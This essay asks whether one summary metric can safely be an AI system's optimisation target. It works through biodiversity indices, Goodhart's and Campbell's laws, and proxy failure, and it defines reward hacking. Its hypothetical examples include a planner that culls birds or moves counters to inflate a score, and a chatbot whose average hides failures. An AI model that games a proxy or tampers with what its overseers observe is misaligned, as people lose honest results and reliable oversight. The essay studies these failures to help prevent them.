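# Whether a single summary metric can safely be an AI system's optimisation target

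## What it means to give an optimiser one number

People who look after something complicated often describe it with one number. An ecologist turns a season of field notes into a diversity index, and a school turns a year of lessons into an average test mark. Such a number, computed from many measurements, is called a summary index or scalar metric.

In much of modern artificial intelligence, a designer picks a score and software searches for whatever raises it, such as a plan or a setting of a model's internal weights. This works well as long as raising the score also gives the designer what they want. When it doesn't, the search can find something that scores highly but that nobody wanted. Economists and social scientists ran into this problem in central banks and school districts in the 1970s, and AI researchers still use the names they gave it. Ecology offers a simple example, because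 the formula for a diversity index is short enough to compute by hand.

### From reporting to steering

Suppose the manager of a small reserve counts 100 birds of four species: 70 starlings, 20 finches, 9 warblers and 1 shrike. Her board wants one figure for the annual report. The commonest choice, according to Fletcher (2025), in *Beyond Species Richness for Biological Conservation*, is species richness, the number of species present. But richness would come out at 4 whether the reserve held one shrike or twenty-five, so she uses the Simpson index instead. This is the chance that two birds picked at random (with the first put back before the second pick) belong to different species. If p₁, p₂ and so on are each species' share of the birds, then

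D = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + p₄²).

Her reserve scores 1 − (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.0081 + 0.0001), or about 0.46. Over the next year she restores a hedge, and the new count is 60, 25, 13 and 2, which raises D to 0.56. The board correctly concludes that the bird life has become more varied. The index leaves out a good deal, such as the total number of birds and whether the shrikes bred, but the omissions do no harm here because she restored the hedge for the birds' sake and used the index only to record the result.

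Now the board buys planning software, gives it D as its goal, and asks for the best action. The software is an optimiser, meaning any process that searches for actions or systems that score higher on a given number. A farmer who breeds only from the hens that lay most is also running one. One available action is to shoot 50 starlings, which would leave 20, 20, 9 and 1, with a D of about 0.65. That is well above the hedge's score, so the planner recommends the cull. Half the birds would be gone and no other species would have gained any. The software is still working correctly, because it was comparing the two actions on D, which does not depend on the total number of birds.

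The formula is the same in both cases, but the set of actions behind the score differs. While the manager was only reporting D, it rose and fell with things she cared about, partly because she took the kind of actions a person who cares about birds would take. The planner ranks every action it can represent by D alone, including actions no manager would consider. The correlation that held across her choices may not hold across that larger set.

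The true objective is what the designers care about, whether or not anyone can write it down, such as a reserve with thriving populations of native birds. For protected land in general, *The mismeasure of conservation* (2021) states the objective more carefully as the loss avoided plus the recovery promoted, relative to what would have happened without protection. Even an objective stated this precisely may be impossible to measure directly, because nobody can observe what would have happened to a protected reserve without protection. A proxy is the number optimised in place of the true objective, as D is for the planner. A degenerate optimum is a state that scores at or near the top of an index but lacks what the index was meant to track. For example, a reserve with four birds left, one of each species, has a D of 0.75, the highest value four species can produce.

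### Reinforcement learning, as far as it matters here

Many AI systems acquire their behaviour through reinforcement learning. The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), describes this as learning how to match actions to situations to maximise a numerical reward. Nobody tells the learner which actions are right. It tries different actions, and training makes the ones that led to more reward more likely.

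The learner is usually called the agent, and everything it acts on is the environment. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns a new situation (a "state") and a reward. The reward is the number that training is meant to increase, such as the +1 a chess program receives for a win. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each situation, such as "if starlings make up more than half the count, cull ten". A policy may choose actions partly at random.

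Training aims to increase the expected total of rewards over time, so an action can be worth taking for a reward that arrives much later. Suppose the reserve planner is a reinforcement learner and its reward each year is that year's change in D. Over ten years the changes add up to the final D minus the starting D, so the values of D in between don't affect the total. A policy that wrecked the reserve in year two and left it with four birds of different species in year ten would receive as much reward as one that ended with four thousand birds and the same D.

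Chess mostly avoids the problems of optimising a single number because its rules settle who won, so the designer can reward exactly what they want. *Goals and Rewards*, a reader's notes on a textbook, repeats the book's advice to reward a chess program only for winning and never for sub-goals like capturing pieces, since the program may then pursue captures even if it loses the game. No such rule determines how well a nature reserve is doing or whether a chatbot's answer is helpful.

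*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the problem in large AI models, defines the proxy gap as r\* − r̃, where r\* is the true objective and r̃ is the proxy reward used in training. On its definition, a designer has misspecified the reward whenever r̃ does not preserve the order in which r\* ranks the options. The hedge and the cull are an example, since the board prefers the hedge and D prefers the cull. A proxy whose values are far off can still be harmless if it ranks every option correctly, whereas one pair in the wrong order is a fault, though it only does damage if the search reaches that pair. Researchers use the term reward hacking when training moves a system towards outputs that raise the reward and fail or harm the true objective.

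### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation, which they could not set directly, so they targeted measures of the money supply that had moved steadily with incomes and prices. In a first-person account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), the economist Charles Goodhart recalls that many of these relationships had broken down by 1975. "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us," a governor of the Bank of Canada is supposed to have remarked. Some breakdown was to be expected after an oil shock and a burst of inflation, but Goodhart was struck that it seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

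Goodhart offered his law at a conference in Sydney that year: a statistical regularity that people have observed "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as a throwaway line and says it rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Most people know Marilyn Strathern's later version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* recounts that she was writing about indicators of university quality, such as student numbers and publication counts. Goodhart also points out, as her version does not, that the authorities who set a target want to be seen to meet it, so they may change their own conduct or look away when others manipulate the figure.

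Donald Campbell, an American social psychologist, came to much the same view from the evaluation of social programmes. *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) states what is now called Campbell's law, that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the indicator and the more likely it is to distort the process it was supposed to monitor. Campbell's law goes further than Goodhart's, which is about a relationship breaking down, because it includes damage to the thing being measured.

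Numerical targets have distorted the work they were meant to improve. In Texarkana, private contractors taught struggling pupils for a fee that depended on gains in test scores, and they taught the answers to items on the final test. Soviet factories judged by the weight of their output made the heaviest goods they could, such as the largest nails, while those judged by the number of items made the smallest. Police departments under pressure to solve more crimes left complaints unrecorded and offered burglars lighter sentences for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which they had probably not committed.

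Campbell called this evidence "predominantly anecdotal", and it is. His most useful case may be Chicago, where people distrusted the city's voting figures but trusted its census figures, even though the vote had far more safeguards. He thought they were right, because votes had always decided jobs and money, while the census had until recently decided very little. Goodhart likewise observed that targeted aggregates fared worse than untargeted ones. Neither comparison is a controlled experiment, but both are better evidence than a list of scandals, because each compares a number under pressure with a similar number that was not.

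In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted a target for 2020 that asked for protected areas to be well managed, well connected and representative of different ecosystems, and to cover 17% of land and 10% of the sea. The percentages were easy to measure, and they became the target in practice. Barnes, Glew and colleagues, in *Prevent perverse outcomes from global protected area policy*, reported that at least 40% of nations had reached the 17%, while the range of ecosystems under protection had improved no more than if governments had placed the new areas at random. They blame the incentive, because a country scores best by protecting large tracts that nobody else wants. They compare this to judging a health service by its number of beds without checking whether it has doctors or whether the patients live. The figures fit the incentive explanation but do not prove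 it, since governments might have favoured cheap, remote land even without a target. Newton (2011), in *Implications of Goodhart's Law for monitoring global biodiversity loss*, similarly argued that the Red List Index, which tracks how close groups of species are to extinction, could lose the information that made it useful once it became a policy target.

### What these cases have in common

In 1902 French officials in Hanoi, afraid of plague, paid residents for each rat tail they handed in. Thousands of tails came in, but people also reported live rats without tails, and some residents bred rats for the bounty. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) open *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* with this story. They argue that the same mechanism, which they call proxy failure, underlies Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and many cases in economics, biology and machine learning.

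Their account has four parts. A *regulator* (the colonial government) has a *goal* (fewer rats) and rewards or selects *agents* (the residents) according to a *proxy* (tails). The article gives three reasons why regulators can rarely drop the proxy and work from the goal itself. Many goals are too hard to observe for a regulator to reward them directly, as nobody could run a continuous rat census. No regulator can foresee everything that agents might do. A regulator also has to choose between options, and if its choices are to be consistent, so that preferring A to B and B to C means preferring A to C, it must be able to rank them. A ranking can be written as a single number for each option. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* adds the constraint of time. A journal would like to know whether a study will replicate, for example, but has to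 decide whether to accept it before anyone knows.

Pressure towards failure then arises if feedback depends on the proxy, so that something pushes it upward, and the system is complex enough that the proxy can be raised without advancing the goal. In the reserve, planting a hedge raises D by making bird life healthier, but shooting starlings also raises D without making it healthier. John and colleagues think that more complex systems offer more ways to raise the proxy without advancing the goal, and that these often take less effort, though they say this still needs rigorous testing.

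The article makes two further claims that matter for AI. First, proxy failure requires neither cheating nor awareness, because selection among random variations will sooner or later find whatever raises the proxy most efficiently. Second, pressure on a proxy does not guarantee failure. Sometimes the proxy is causally tied to the goal and cannot be faked, as biologists assume for certain honest signals between animals. Sometimes it inflates, as school grades do, but still shows who did better than whom. The article also treats agents' other aims as a limit on how far they will chase the proxy. A Hanoi rat-catcher had neighbours to consider, and a teacher paid by test scores usually still wants the children to learn. A machine may lack this constraint, since a planner trained on D alone has no other aims to limit its pursuit of D.

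### Three ways a score can rise wrongly

"The metric was gamed" covers several different faults, and they need different repairs.

One is omission. The cull raised D because D has no term for the number of birds. Wang and colleagues describe a score as compressing many features into one value, so quite different outcomes can receive the same value. Their example is a valid proof and a fabricated one that a weak checker marks alike.

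Another problem is bad data. Suppose the planner also decides where volunteers stand to count. It could move them away from the starling roost, and the recorded counts might then be 20, 20, 9 and 1. These give the same 0.65 as the cull, though all 100 birds are still in the trees. The unrecorded police complaints are also an example of bad data. Wang and colleagues likewise treat tampering with tests, logs and observation channels as a separate category.

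The remaining fault is combining measures badly. Suppose the board learns from the cull and adds the missing term, so that the score becomes D plus the number of birds divided by 100. The hedge year now scores 0.56 + 1 = 1.56, but a reserve with 300 starlings and nothing else scores 0 + 3 = 3. The score includes both variety and numbers, and the counts are accurate, so the mistake is adding the two terms together. D is always below 1 and the bird term has no upper limit, so enough starlings will outweigh any loss of variety, and the board never chose how many birds should make up for how much variety.

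These categories can overlap. For example, teaching the answers to a test could count as corrupting the data or as exploiting what a short test leaves out. From here on, the main subject is omission and bad combination, because both can happen when every measurement is accurate. Audits and better instruments can help with bad data, but not with these two problems.

Adding together two sensible numbers can go this wrong, which raises the question of whether a goal should be a single number at all. One side holds that a well-chosen number can express any goal. The best-known statement of this view is the reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, co-author of the textbook above, that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of one reward signal. The argument from consistent choice also supports this view. The other side holds that some goals need several numbers,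 or rules that no gain elsewhere can override. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, count the hypothesis among the dogmas that have shaped their field, while Bowling, Martin and colleagues, in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out to specify the conditions a goal must meet for it to hold. The two sides may partly be talking about different things, since a number that ranks every option correctly could exist without anyone being able to write it down. Campbell assumed that several imperfect indicators would do better than one, but admitted that at least one earlier writer on performance measures doubted it.

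## Finding out what an index does not register

However that dispute is resolved, someone who needs a target this year has to choose among existing indices. Every index has insensitivities, which are changes that matter to people but leave the index unmoved or move it the wrong way. A designer can find many of them before any software does by inventing a small example, changing it in a way people would mind, and calculating the index before and after. Diversity indices suit this method because one short formula covers most of the popular ones.

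### One formula behind the familiar indices

The ecologist Mark Hill introduced the formula in 1973, and Leinster (2020), in *Entropy and diversity*, works through its mathematics. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be each species' share of the animals in a place. The Hill number of order q is then

D_q = (p₁^q + p₂^q + …)^(1/(1 − q)).

The sum runs over the species present, and the user can set q to any number from zero upwards. The result is an effective number of species. Eight equally common species score 8 for any q, so a reserve that scores 3.2 is slightly more diverse, at the chosen q, than one with three equally common species.

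Particular values of q give indices that ecologists know by other names.

- At q = 0 every share raised to the power 0 is 1, so the sum counts the species. This is species richness.
- At q = 1 the formula would divide by zero, but its values settle on a limit as q gets close to 1. The limit is the exponential of Shannon entropy, exp(−(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)). Shannon entropy comes from information theory and measures how unsure one is about the species of an animal picked at random.
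- At q = 2 the result is 1/(p₁² + p₂² + …), the inverse Simpson index. If D is the Simpson index that the reserve manager used for her birds, this is 1/(1 − D).
- As q goes to infinity the result approaches 1 divided by the largest share. This is the Berger–Parker index, and it depends on the commonest species alone.

Political scientists use the same formula, with parties in place of species, to work out the effective number of parties in a parliament.

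The order q of a Hill number sets how much rare species count. A species' rarity is 1 divided by its share of the animals, so a species making up half of them has a rarity of 2 and one making up a hundredth has a rarity of 100. A Hill number is an average of these rarities, weighted by each species' share. At q = 0 it is the ordinary average, which a few very large rarities can raise a lot. At q = 1 it is the geometric mean and at q = 2 the harmonic mean. Large rarities affect the geometric mean less than the ordinary average, and the harmonic mean less still. At infinite q it is the smallest rarity, which belongs to the most common species.

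Leinster calls q a "viewpoint parameter". Someone who thinks every species is precious would set it low, while someone who cares about the common species that contribute most to how an ecosystem functions would set it high. *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* (Leinster and Meckes, 2015) treats both as reasonable positions that scientists take.

### A cull that raises the index

Suppose a reserve holds five species, with populations of 50, 30, 15, 4 and 1. Over a year, the managers cull the most common species from 50 to 30, and the only member of the rarest species dies.

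| Order | Index | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0 | Species richness | 5 | 4 |
| q = 1 | Exponential of Shannon entropy | 3.21 | 3.33 |
| q = 2 | Inverse Simpson | 2.75 | 3.06 |
| q = ∞ | Berger–Parker | 2.00 | 2.63 |
| | Total animals | 100 | 79 |

The reserve has lost a species and 21% of its animals, but three of the four indices have gone up because the cull affects them more than the extinction does. Losing the rarest species alone would lower the q = 1 index from 3.21 to 3.07 and the q = 2 index from 2.75 to 2.69, while the cull alone would raise them to 3.50 and 3.13.

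A smaller cull can also offset the extinction in the index. At q = 2, removing three of the fifty animals of the most common species is enough, and at q = 1 it takes eleven. At q = 0, no cull is enough. The choice of q therefore sets how many common animals count as much as a rare species, even if the designer didn't intend it. An optimiser would make that trade wherever it was easy.

In this reserve, the change counts as a loss of diversity when q is below about 0.75 and as a gain when q is above it. Such reversals are common in field data. Leinster uses data on marine organisms at 16 sites on the Norwegian continental shelf and finds that in at least 53 of the 120 pairs of sites, which site is more diverse depends on q. He warns that scientists may, knowingly or not, pick the index that best supports the conclusion they want. He recommends plotting the Hill number against q, a curve called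 a diversity profile, so that readers can see the results for every value of q at once.

That works well for a report but not for an optimiser, because when two curves cross, neither option is better until someone picks a q or a rule for reducing each curve to a single number.

### Four changes and what the formula does with them

The parameter q controls how insensitive the index is to rare species, and this insensitivity can be extreme. Leinster notes that there are eight species of great ape and that humans make up 99.99% of the individuals. Richness is 8, while the index is about 1.001 at q = 1 and about 1.0002 at q = 2. If all the gorillas, chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans died out, both values would fall to exactly 1, so preventing those extinctions would barely affect the score of a system optimising either one.

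Redundancy depends on how alike the species are, which Hill numbers do not register. Leinster and Meckes compare a meadow of ten grasses with a meadow of ten dramatically different plants. If each species has a tenth of the ground, both meadows score exactly 10 at every value of q, although most people would call the second more diverse. The formula uses only the species' shares, so it treats any two species as having nothing in common. Leinster and Meckes call this assumption the "naive model" and point out that the most popular diversity measures all make it. Eguchi (2026), in *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity*, likewise observes that two communities can have the same Hill number even if the species in one have similar traits and the species in the other have very different ones. Similarity-sensitive indices can distinguish such communities because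 they also use a table of how alike the species are.

Replacing one species with another at the same abundance also leaves the score unchanged. Suppose an alien species drives out the third species in the five-species reserve and settles at the same 15 individuals. The shares are still 50, 30, 15, 4 and 1 per cent, so the score is the same at every q. Leinster proves that a full diversity profile contains all the information about the shares except which species has which share, so the replacement doesn't change the profile either.

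Scale is the last of the four. Like the Simpson index, every Hill number ignores the total number of organisms, so none of them changes if a fire kills half the trees of each species in a forest. Leinster and Meckes add that they also stay the same if a patient loses 90% of each species of gut bacteria. Diversity measured this way is like temperature, which is the same for a cup of water as for the whole pan.

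Changing q helps only with rarity. A cleverer formula that still uses only shares is unlikely to help much, because Leinster proves that the Hill numbers are the only diversity measures that meet certain natural requirements. The other three insensitivities come from the input. To remove them, an index must also take in how alike the species are, which species they are, or how many animals there are.

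The four checks also apply to scores unrelated to wildlife. Suppose a company judges a chatbot by its mean mark on 1,000 test questions, and the mean is 8 out of 10. If the chatbot starts scoring zero on the only four questions about drug doses, the mean falls to 7.97. If 900 of the questions are variations on one theme, the mean mostly measures that theme. A gain on poetry questions can offset a loss on medical ones. If the chatbot stops answering half the questions and the company averages only the answers it gets, the mean can stay at 8.

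### Species richness and token introductions

Fletcher describes an asymmetry in species richness, the count of species obtained by setting q to 0. Richness rises when a single individual of a new species appears, but falls only when every individual of a species is gone. It may therefore be a less safe choice than it looks, even though low values of q protect rare species and richness is easy to measure and explain.

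This makes richness very easy to raise. Suppose someone releases into the five-species reserve one animal from each of five species that have never lived there. The reserve now has 105 animals, and richness has doubled from 5 to 10. None of the newcomers has a mate and all may be dead by spring, but an autumn count would still include them. The other Hill numbers are harder to inflate this way, but they still rise. The q = 1 index goes from 3.21 to 3.97 and the q = 2 index from 2.75 to 3.02.

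Species richness can mislead even when nobody is gaming it. As conditions change, surveys tend to detect the arrival of new species before the disappearance of old ones, so richness can hold steady or rise while most species are declining. Fletcher thinks this has confused a long dispute about whether local biodiversity is falling. A global meta-analysis of plant surveys found no net change in richness over time, whereas studies that take abundance into account frequently find declines.

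A species count also does not measure whether the species will last. One stray animal, or a population that survives only because animals keep arriving from elsewhere, adds as much to the count as a large breeding population. Wildlife-friendly farmland in Costa Rica can have many species, but they are often less likely to breed there than in nearby protected areas.

Substitution also occurs in real projects. In north-east England, researchers followed the birds on abandoned farmland for 33 years as it turned to shrubland, with the aim of restoring woodland. Woodland birds increased in both number of species and abundance. Total richness fell because farmland birds left, so anyone judging the project by richness would have called it a failure. Fletcher's reanalysis found that the Shannon index was misleading in the same way, while the Simpson index rose slightly.

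The most serious example concerns farming in Ghana. On 25 one-kilometre squares there, bird richness fell steeply as farm yields rose, with a correlation of −0.84. Choosing by richness on those squares would therefore seem to favour low-yield farming spread over the whole region. At 2007 levels of production, that would leave almost half of the bird species with less than half the population they would have without farms. High-yield farming on less land, with the rest left wild, would reduce that share to zero. Richness describes the farmed squares fairly, but choosing by it would lead to the wrong decision for the region because many species, including most of the endemic and threatened ones, decline sharply with even a little farming. The regional populations come from a model rather than from counts, though Fletcher reports that a study of birds, beetles and trees in Mexico reached similar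 conclusions.

Species richness remains popular despite these problems. In a recent summary of 237 comparisons of how biodiversity responds to environmental change, 80% used richness and 18% used no other measure. Fletcher advises researchers never to report total richness alone, to track which species are present, and to measure how many there are of each. He acknowledges that abundance is harder to estimate and fluctuates more, but he often prefers imperfect abundance figures to none.

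### Counting animals

An index that adds up all the animals can rise while most species decline. In the five-species reserve, suppose the most common species triples to 150 while the others fall to 15, 7, 2 and 0. Total abundance rises from 100 to 174, even though four of the five species have fallen by at least half. Fletcher advises against lumping counts together because one prolific species can raise the total by itself.

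Many ecologists prefer an index that averages the proportional change in each species' numbers. Each species' present number is divided by its starting number, and the index is the geometric mean of these ratios, which is the nth root of their product for n species. A halving counts the same for a rare species as for a common one, and a doubling exactly cancels a halving.

Very small populations can distort the index because they can change by enormous proportions. Suppose nine species each have 1,000 animals and fall to 800, while a tenth rises from 2 animals to 20. The index is the tenth root of 0.8⁹ × 10, which is about 1.03. It has risen by 3% although the reserve has lost nearly 1,800 of its 9,002 animals and nine of its ten species are in decline. Conversely, if nine species rise by 20% and the tenth falls from 20 animals to 2, the index drops by 6%.

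Adding 18 animals to the smallest population, taking it from 2 to 20, raises the index as much as taking one of the others from 1,000 to 10,000. A program told to raise the index would therefore put its effort into the tiniest populations first. Conservationists sometimes want this, since tiny populations are often in the most danger. But the program would do so whether the species was nearly extinct everywhere or the population was just a few strays at the edge of its range.

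Extinction causes a different problem, because when one species reaches zero, the product and the whole index become zero too. Stimpson, Bull and Milner-Gulland, in *Comparing mean species abundance and the biodiversity intactness index*, mention the usual repair, which is to add a small constant to every species' abundance. The size of the constant matters a good deal. If one species of ten goes from 20 to 0 and the others hold steady, the index falls by about 26% when the constant is 1 and by about 41% when it is 0.1.

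The best-known index of this family is the Living Planet Index, produced by the Zoological Society of London and the conservation charity WWF. The October 2026 edition follows 35,803 populations of 5,790 vertebrate species and shows an average decline of 73% between 1970 and 2022, or about 2.5% a year. Daily Sabah's *Global wildlife populations decline 73% over 5 decades* (2026) explains that this is an average rate of decline, not a count of animals lost, and is especially sensitive to changes in populations that were already small.

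The Living Planet Index's 73% average decline hides a wide spread. About half of the populations are stable or growing, according to Scripps News' *Wildlife populations have shrunk 73% since 1970* (2026), and steep falls in the rest drag the average down. If the stable and growing half had on average not changed at all, the other half must have shrunk by about 93% on average to produce a 73% decline overall. This is a rough estimate because it counts every population equally, while a real index may give more weight to some regions or groups of animals. It still shows that the figure doesn't mean every population shrank by about three-quarters. Our World in Data's *The 2024 Living Planet Index reports a 73% average decline* (2024) also warns that people often misread or misreport the figure.

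Some critics go further and say that the index overstates the decline. NEWSru.co.il's *Отчет "Живая планета"*, a Russian-language account of the 2024 edition, reports that these critics question the mathematics behind it but accept that other indicators also show serious deterioration in many populations. The arithmetic alone makes their worry plausible. In a plain geometric mean of 100 populations, ten that fall to a thousandth of their size will halve the index even if the other ninety don't change. The figure could therefore be far off as a measure of how many animals have gone, though a sharp fall is still a reasonable warning that an unusual number of populations are collapsing.

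### Comparing a site with its baseline

Two further indices compare a site with a control, either the same site at an earlier date or a similar site in good condition. Companies use both to report their effect on nature, and investors have started to use them too. Reports often treat the two indices as interchangeable.

Mean Species Abundance is the average, over the species at the control site, of each species' count at the affected site divided by its count at the control site, with each ratio capped at 1. The Biodiversity Intactness Index has a longer formula that can be simplified. Let C be the total number of animals at the control site, P the total at the affected site, and M the number the sites share, which is the sum over species of the smaller of the two counts. The index is M/C if P is no larger than C, and M × P/C² if P is larger.

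The table applies both indices to a reserve of 500, 300, 150, 40 and 10 animals, ten times the numbers in the earlier reserve. Each row shows the reserve after one change.

| Change | Richness | q = 1 | q = 2 | Total animals | Mean Species Abundance | Biodiversity Intactness Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3.21 | 2.75 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Commonest species culled to 300, rarest lost | 4 | 3.33 | 3.06 | 790 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
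| Rarest lost | 4 | 3.07 | 2.69 | 990 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Alien replaces the third species | 5 | 3.21 | 2.75 | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Every species halved | 5 | 3.21 | 2.75 | 500 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Every species halved, 9,500 of one alien arrive | 6 | 1.29 | 1.11 | 10,000 | 0.50 | 5.00 |

Both indices register the substitution and the loss of scale that the Hill numbers leave out, because both compare a site with the species and their abundances at a control site. Neither registers redundancy. They differ most in how they treat rarity, since Mean Species Abundance weights every species equally, while the Biodiversity Intactness Index weights every animal equally.

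Because of that difference, an optimiser would make opposite choices depending on which index was its target. After the cull, the small reserve has 30, 30, 15 and 4 animals left, and the rarest species is gone. Bringing back one individual of the rarest species would raise Mean Species Abundance from 0.72 to 0.92, while bringing back the 20 missing animals of the most common species would raise it only to 0.80. The same changes would raise the Biodiversity Intactness Index by 0.01 and 0.20 respectively.

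The last row of the table shows a more serious fault. The Biodiversity Intactness Index is five times its value for a perfectly intact site, even though half of the native animals have gone and a single alien species makes up 95% of what lives there. Stimpson and colleagues found real cases of this. In one comparison, farmland had gained dozens of new species of ground beetle, often in huge numbers, and lost most of the few native ones. Mean Species Abundance was 0.5 and the Biodiversity Intactness Index was 231. In another, on a Brazilian savanna, the native ants had almost vanished and one abundant new species had arrived. The two indices were 0.007 and 0.69.

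Mean Species Abundance does not count newly arrived species, so an invasion that hasn't yet harmed any native species leaves the index at 1.

Even so, the two indices usually put sites in much the same order. Stimpson and colleagues calculated both for about 19 million simulated pairs of sites and about 1,200 real ones. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of sites in the same order and −1 when they put every pair in opposite orders. τ was 0.72 for the simulated data and 0.63 for the real data. Leaving ties aside, 0.63 means the indices order roughly one pair of real sites in five differently. Agreement was weakest where a site lost species and gained animals, as happens when a few newcomers multiply and the natives disappear.

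Stimpson and colleagues conclude that investors could use either index to rank companies but should not compare one company's Mean Species Abundance with another's Biodiversity Intactness Index, and that a reporting standard should not let each company choose. That seems right, especially if companies act strategically, since a firm whose land has filled up with newcomers could choose the index that gives it the higher score. They prefer Mean Species Abundance for holding companies responsible for damage, because it runs from 0 for destroyed to 1 for intact. They prefer the Biodiversity Intactness Index for rewarding the care of land where nobody expects the original species to return. A restricted version that counts only the control site's species and is capped at 1 would remove the worst of the swamping.

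Readers can also confuse two indices simply because their values look alike. *Nine changes needed to deliver a radical transformation in biodiversity measurement* (Sutherland, Burgess and colleagues, 2026) lists the Living Planet Index at about 70% and the Biodiversity Intactness Index at about 77%, against a critical threshold of about 90%. The first is an average decline since 1970, while the second is how much of an intact community remains.

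### Whether there could be a best index

Because so many biodiversity indices disagree, some philosophers have concluded that the concept of biodiversity itself is flawed. Carlos Santana argues that conservationists should drop the concept and measure particular things they value, while Sahotra Sarkar would reduce it to a few measurable dimensions, with species richness among the best candidates. Bocchi, in *Biodiversity Skepticism and Measurement Practices*, thinks that disagreement between measures doesn't create the problem that both are trying to solve.

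Celsius and Fahrenheit readings have to move together because one temperature causes both. Researchers construct socioeconomic status from income, education and financial security, and they expect some people to score high on one and low on another. If biodiversity is more like socioeconomic status, then measures that diverge are measuring different parts of it. Bocchi cites a case in which an earlier Living Planet Index fell by around 28% between 1970 and 2008 while the number of species in sampled plots rose by 7.6% a decade. Fletcher describes the meta-analysis that Bocchi cites for the second figure as finding no net change, but on either reading the number of species did not fall with the index. This is possible because populations can shrink while new species arrive.

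On this view, no index is best overall, and a measure should be judged by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose. Doctors measure health by body mass index for one purpose and by cholesterol for another, and they don't abandon the concept of health because the two sometimes disagree. A project to preserve an existing ecosystem may do well to count species, while one that restores a damaged ecosystem may need to measure how the ecosystem functions. Fletcher would accept this test, since his first piece of advice is to choose metrics that suit the objective, but he objects that species richness seldom suits conservationists' objectives.

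Bocchi's defence is convincing for people who use an index to learn something. It is less convincing for someone who plans to use one as an optimisation target, because a program told only to lower a patient's body mass index might starve them, which a doctor would never do.

Bocchi suggests that biodiversity might be whatever emerges from assessing all the measures jointly, but does not address how to do that. Anyone who wants a single figure still has to decide how much each measure counts relative to the others, which the reserve's board never did for variety and numbers.

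## Working out what the highest score looks like

Testing small changes shows what an index fails to measure near one state. An optimiser moves away from that state towards the highest score it can reach. Before making an index a target, people should therefore work out which state scores highest and ask whether anybody would want it.

Some indices have no highest score, so a search for higher values has no natural stopping point. A geometric mean of proportional changes, like the one behind the Living Planet Index, keeps rising as long as populations grow. The Biodiversity Intactness Index keeps rising as non-native animals arrive, provided some native animals remain.

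### The top of a Hill number

With n species, the highest possible Hill number is n, and equal shares reach it at every q. No state can score more, because a Hill number never rises as q rises, and at q = 0 it is the number of species present, which is at most n. When q is above 0, only equal shares reach n.

In the five-species reserve, this means that each species makes up 20% of the animals. Five animals, one of each species, would be enough, just as four birds were enough for the top Simpson score. Even with large populations, equal abundance is a strange goal because it requires as many top predators as insects. A wood with ten owls, ten voles and ten beetles has the highest score possible for three species, but the owls would soon starve. *Information Geometry for Maximum Diversity Distributions* (Eguchi, 2024) notes that perfect evenness is rare in real ecosystems and that reaching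 the maximum "may not always be ecologically desirable or feasible".

At q = 0 the shares don't matter, and any state that contains all the species has the top score.

### An index that allows for similar species

Giving every species an equal share also treats near-identical species as if they had nothing in common. The Leinster–Cobbold index, published by Tom Leinster and Christina Cobbold in 2012, accounts for similarity with a similarity matrix, a table Z whose entry Z_ij measures how alike species i and j are, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The entries can come from genetic data or from a family tree. One simple scheme that Leinster and Meckes describe gives 0.8 to two species of the same genus, 0.5 to two of the same family but different genera, and 0 to any other pair.

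The next step is to work out each species' *ordinariness*, which is the average similarity between a member of that species and an animal picked at random from the whole community:

(Zp)_i = Z_i1 p₁ + Z_i2 p₂ + …

The index then takes the same kind of average as a Hill number, but with 1 divided by ordinariness in place of rarity:

D = (p₁(Zp)₁^(q−1) + p₂(Zp)₂^(q−1) + …)^(1/(1−q)).

The sum is over the species present, and q = 1 and infinite q again need limits. If no two species are at all similar, each species' ordinariness equals its share and the index equals the Hill number. At q = 2, the index is 1 divided by the average similarity of two animals picked at random.

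If a meadow has ten equally common grasses from one family, each from a different genus, then each grass has an ordinariness of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, and the meadow scores 1/0.55, or about 1.8, at every q. Ten equally common plants from ten different families would still score 10.

The Leinster–Cobbold index also limits how much anyone can raise the score by changing the list of species. Leinster describes a community with shares of 10%, 30% and 60%, in which taxonomists reclassify the most common species as two equally common ones. At infinite q, the Hill number doubles from 1.67 to 3.33, though the animals are the same. If the two new species have a similarity of 0.9, the Leinster–Cobbold index rises only to 1.75.

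Leinster's main example of a maximum is a pond with one species of newt and two of frog. The frog species have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.4 to the newt. If the two frog species were identical, the best mixture would be half newts and a quarter of each frog species. The maximum lies between that mixture and equal thirds, at 0.478 newts and 0.261 of each frog. At those shares all three species have the same ordinariness, 0.687, and the score is 1/0.687, or about 1.46.

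This looks like a sensible goal, and it keeps all three species, but an optimiser that can't reach it exactly may still do harm. A pond split equally among the three species scores at most 1.43, whatever the value of q. A pond of half newts and half frogs of a single species scores slightly more at every q, although its score also rounds to about 1.43. A planner choosing only between those two ponds would therefore wipe out one of the frog species.

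### One maximum for every q

Different values of q often rank two communities differently in diversity. Even so, *A maximum entropy theorem with applications to the measurement of biodiversity* (Leinster, 2009) proves that for any symmetric similarity matrix, some set of shares maximises the Leinster–Cobbold index at every q at once, and the highest score is the same at every q. Leinster's later paper with Meckes has a simpler proof, which goes roughly as follows.

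- For any community, the index falls as q rises, unless all the species present are equally ordinary, in which case it is the same at every q.
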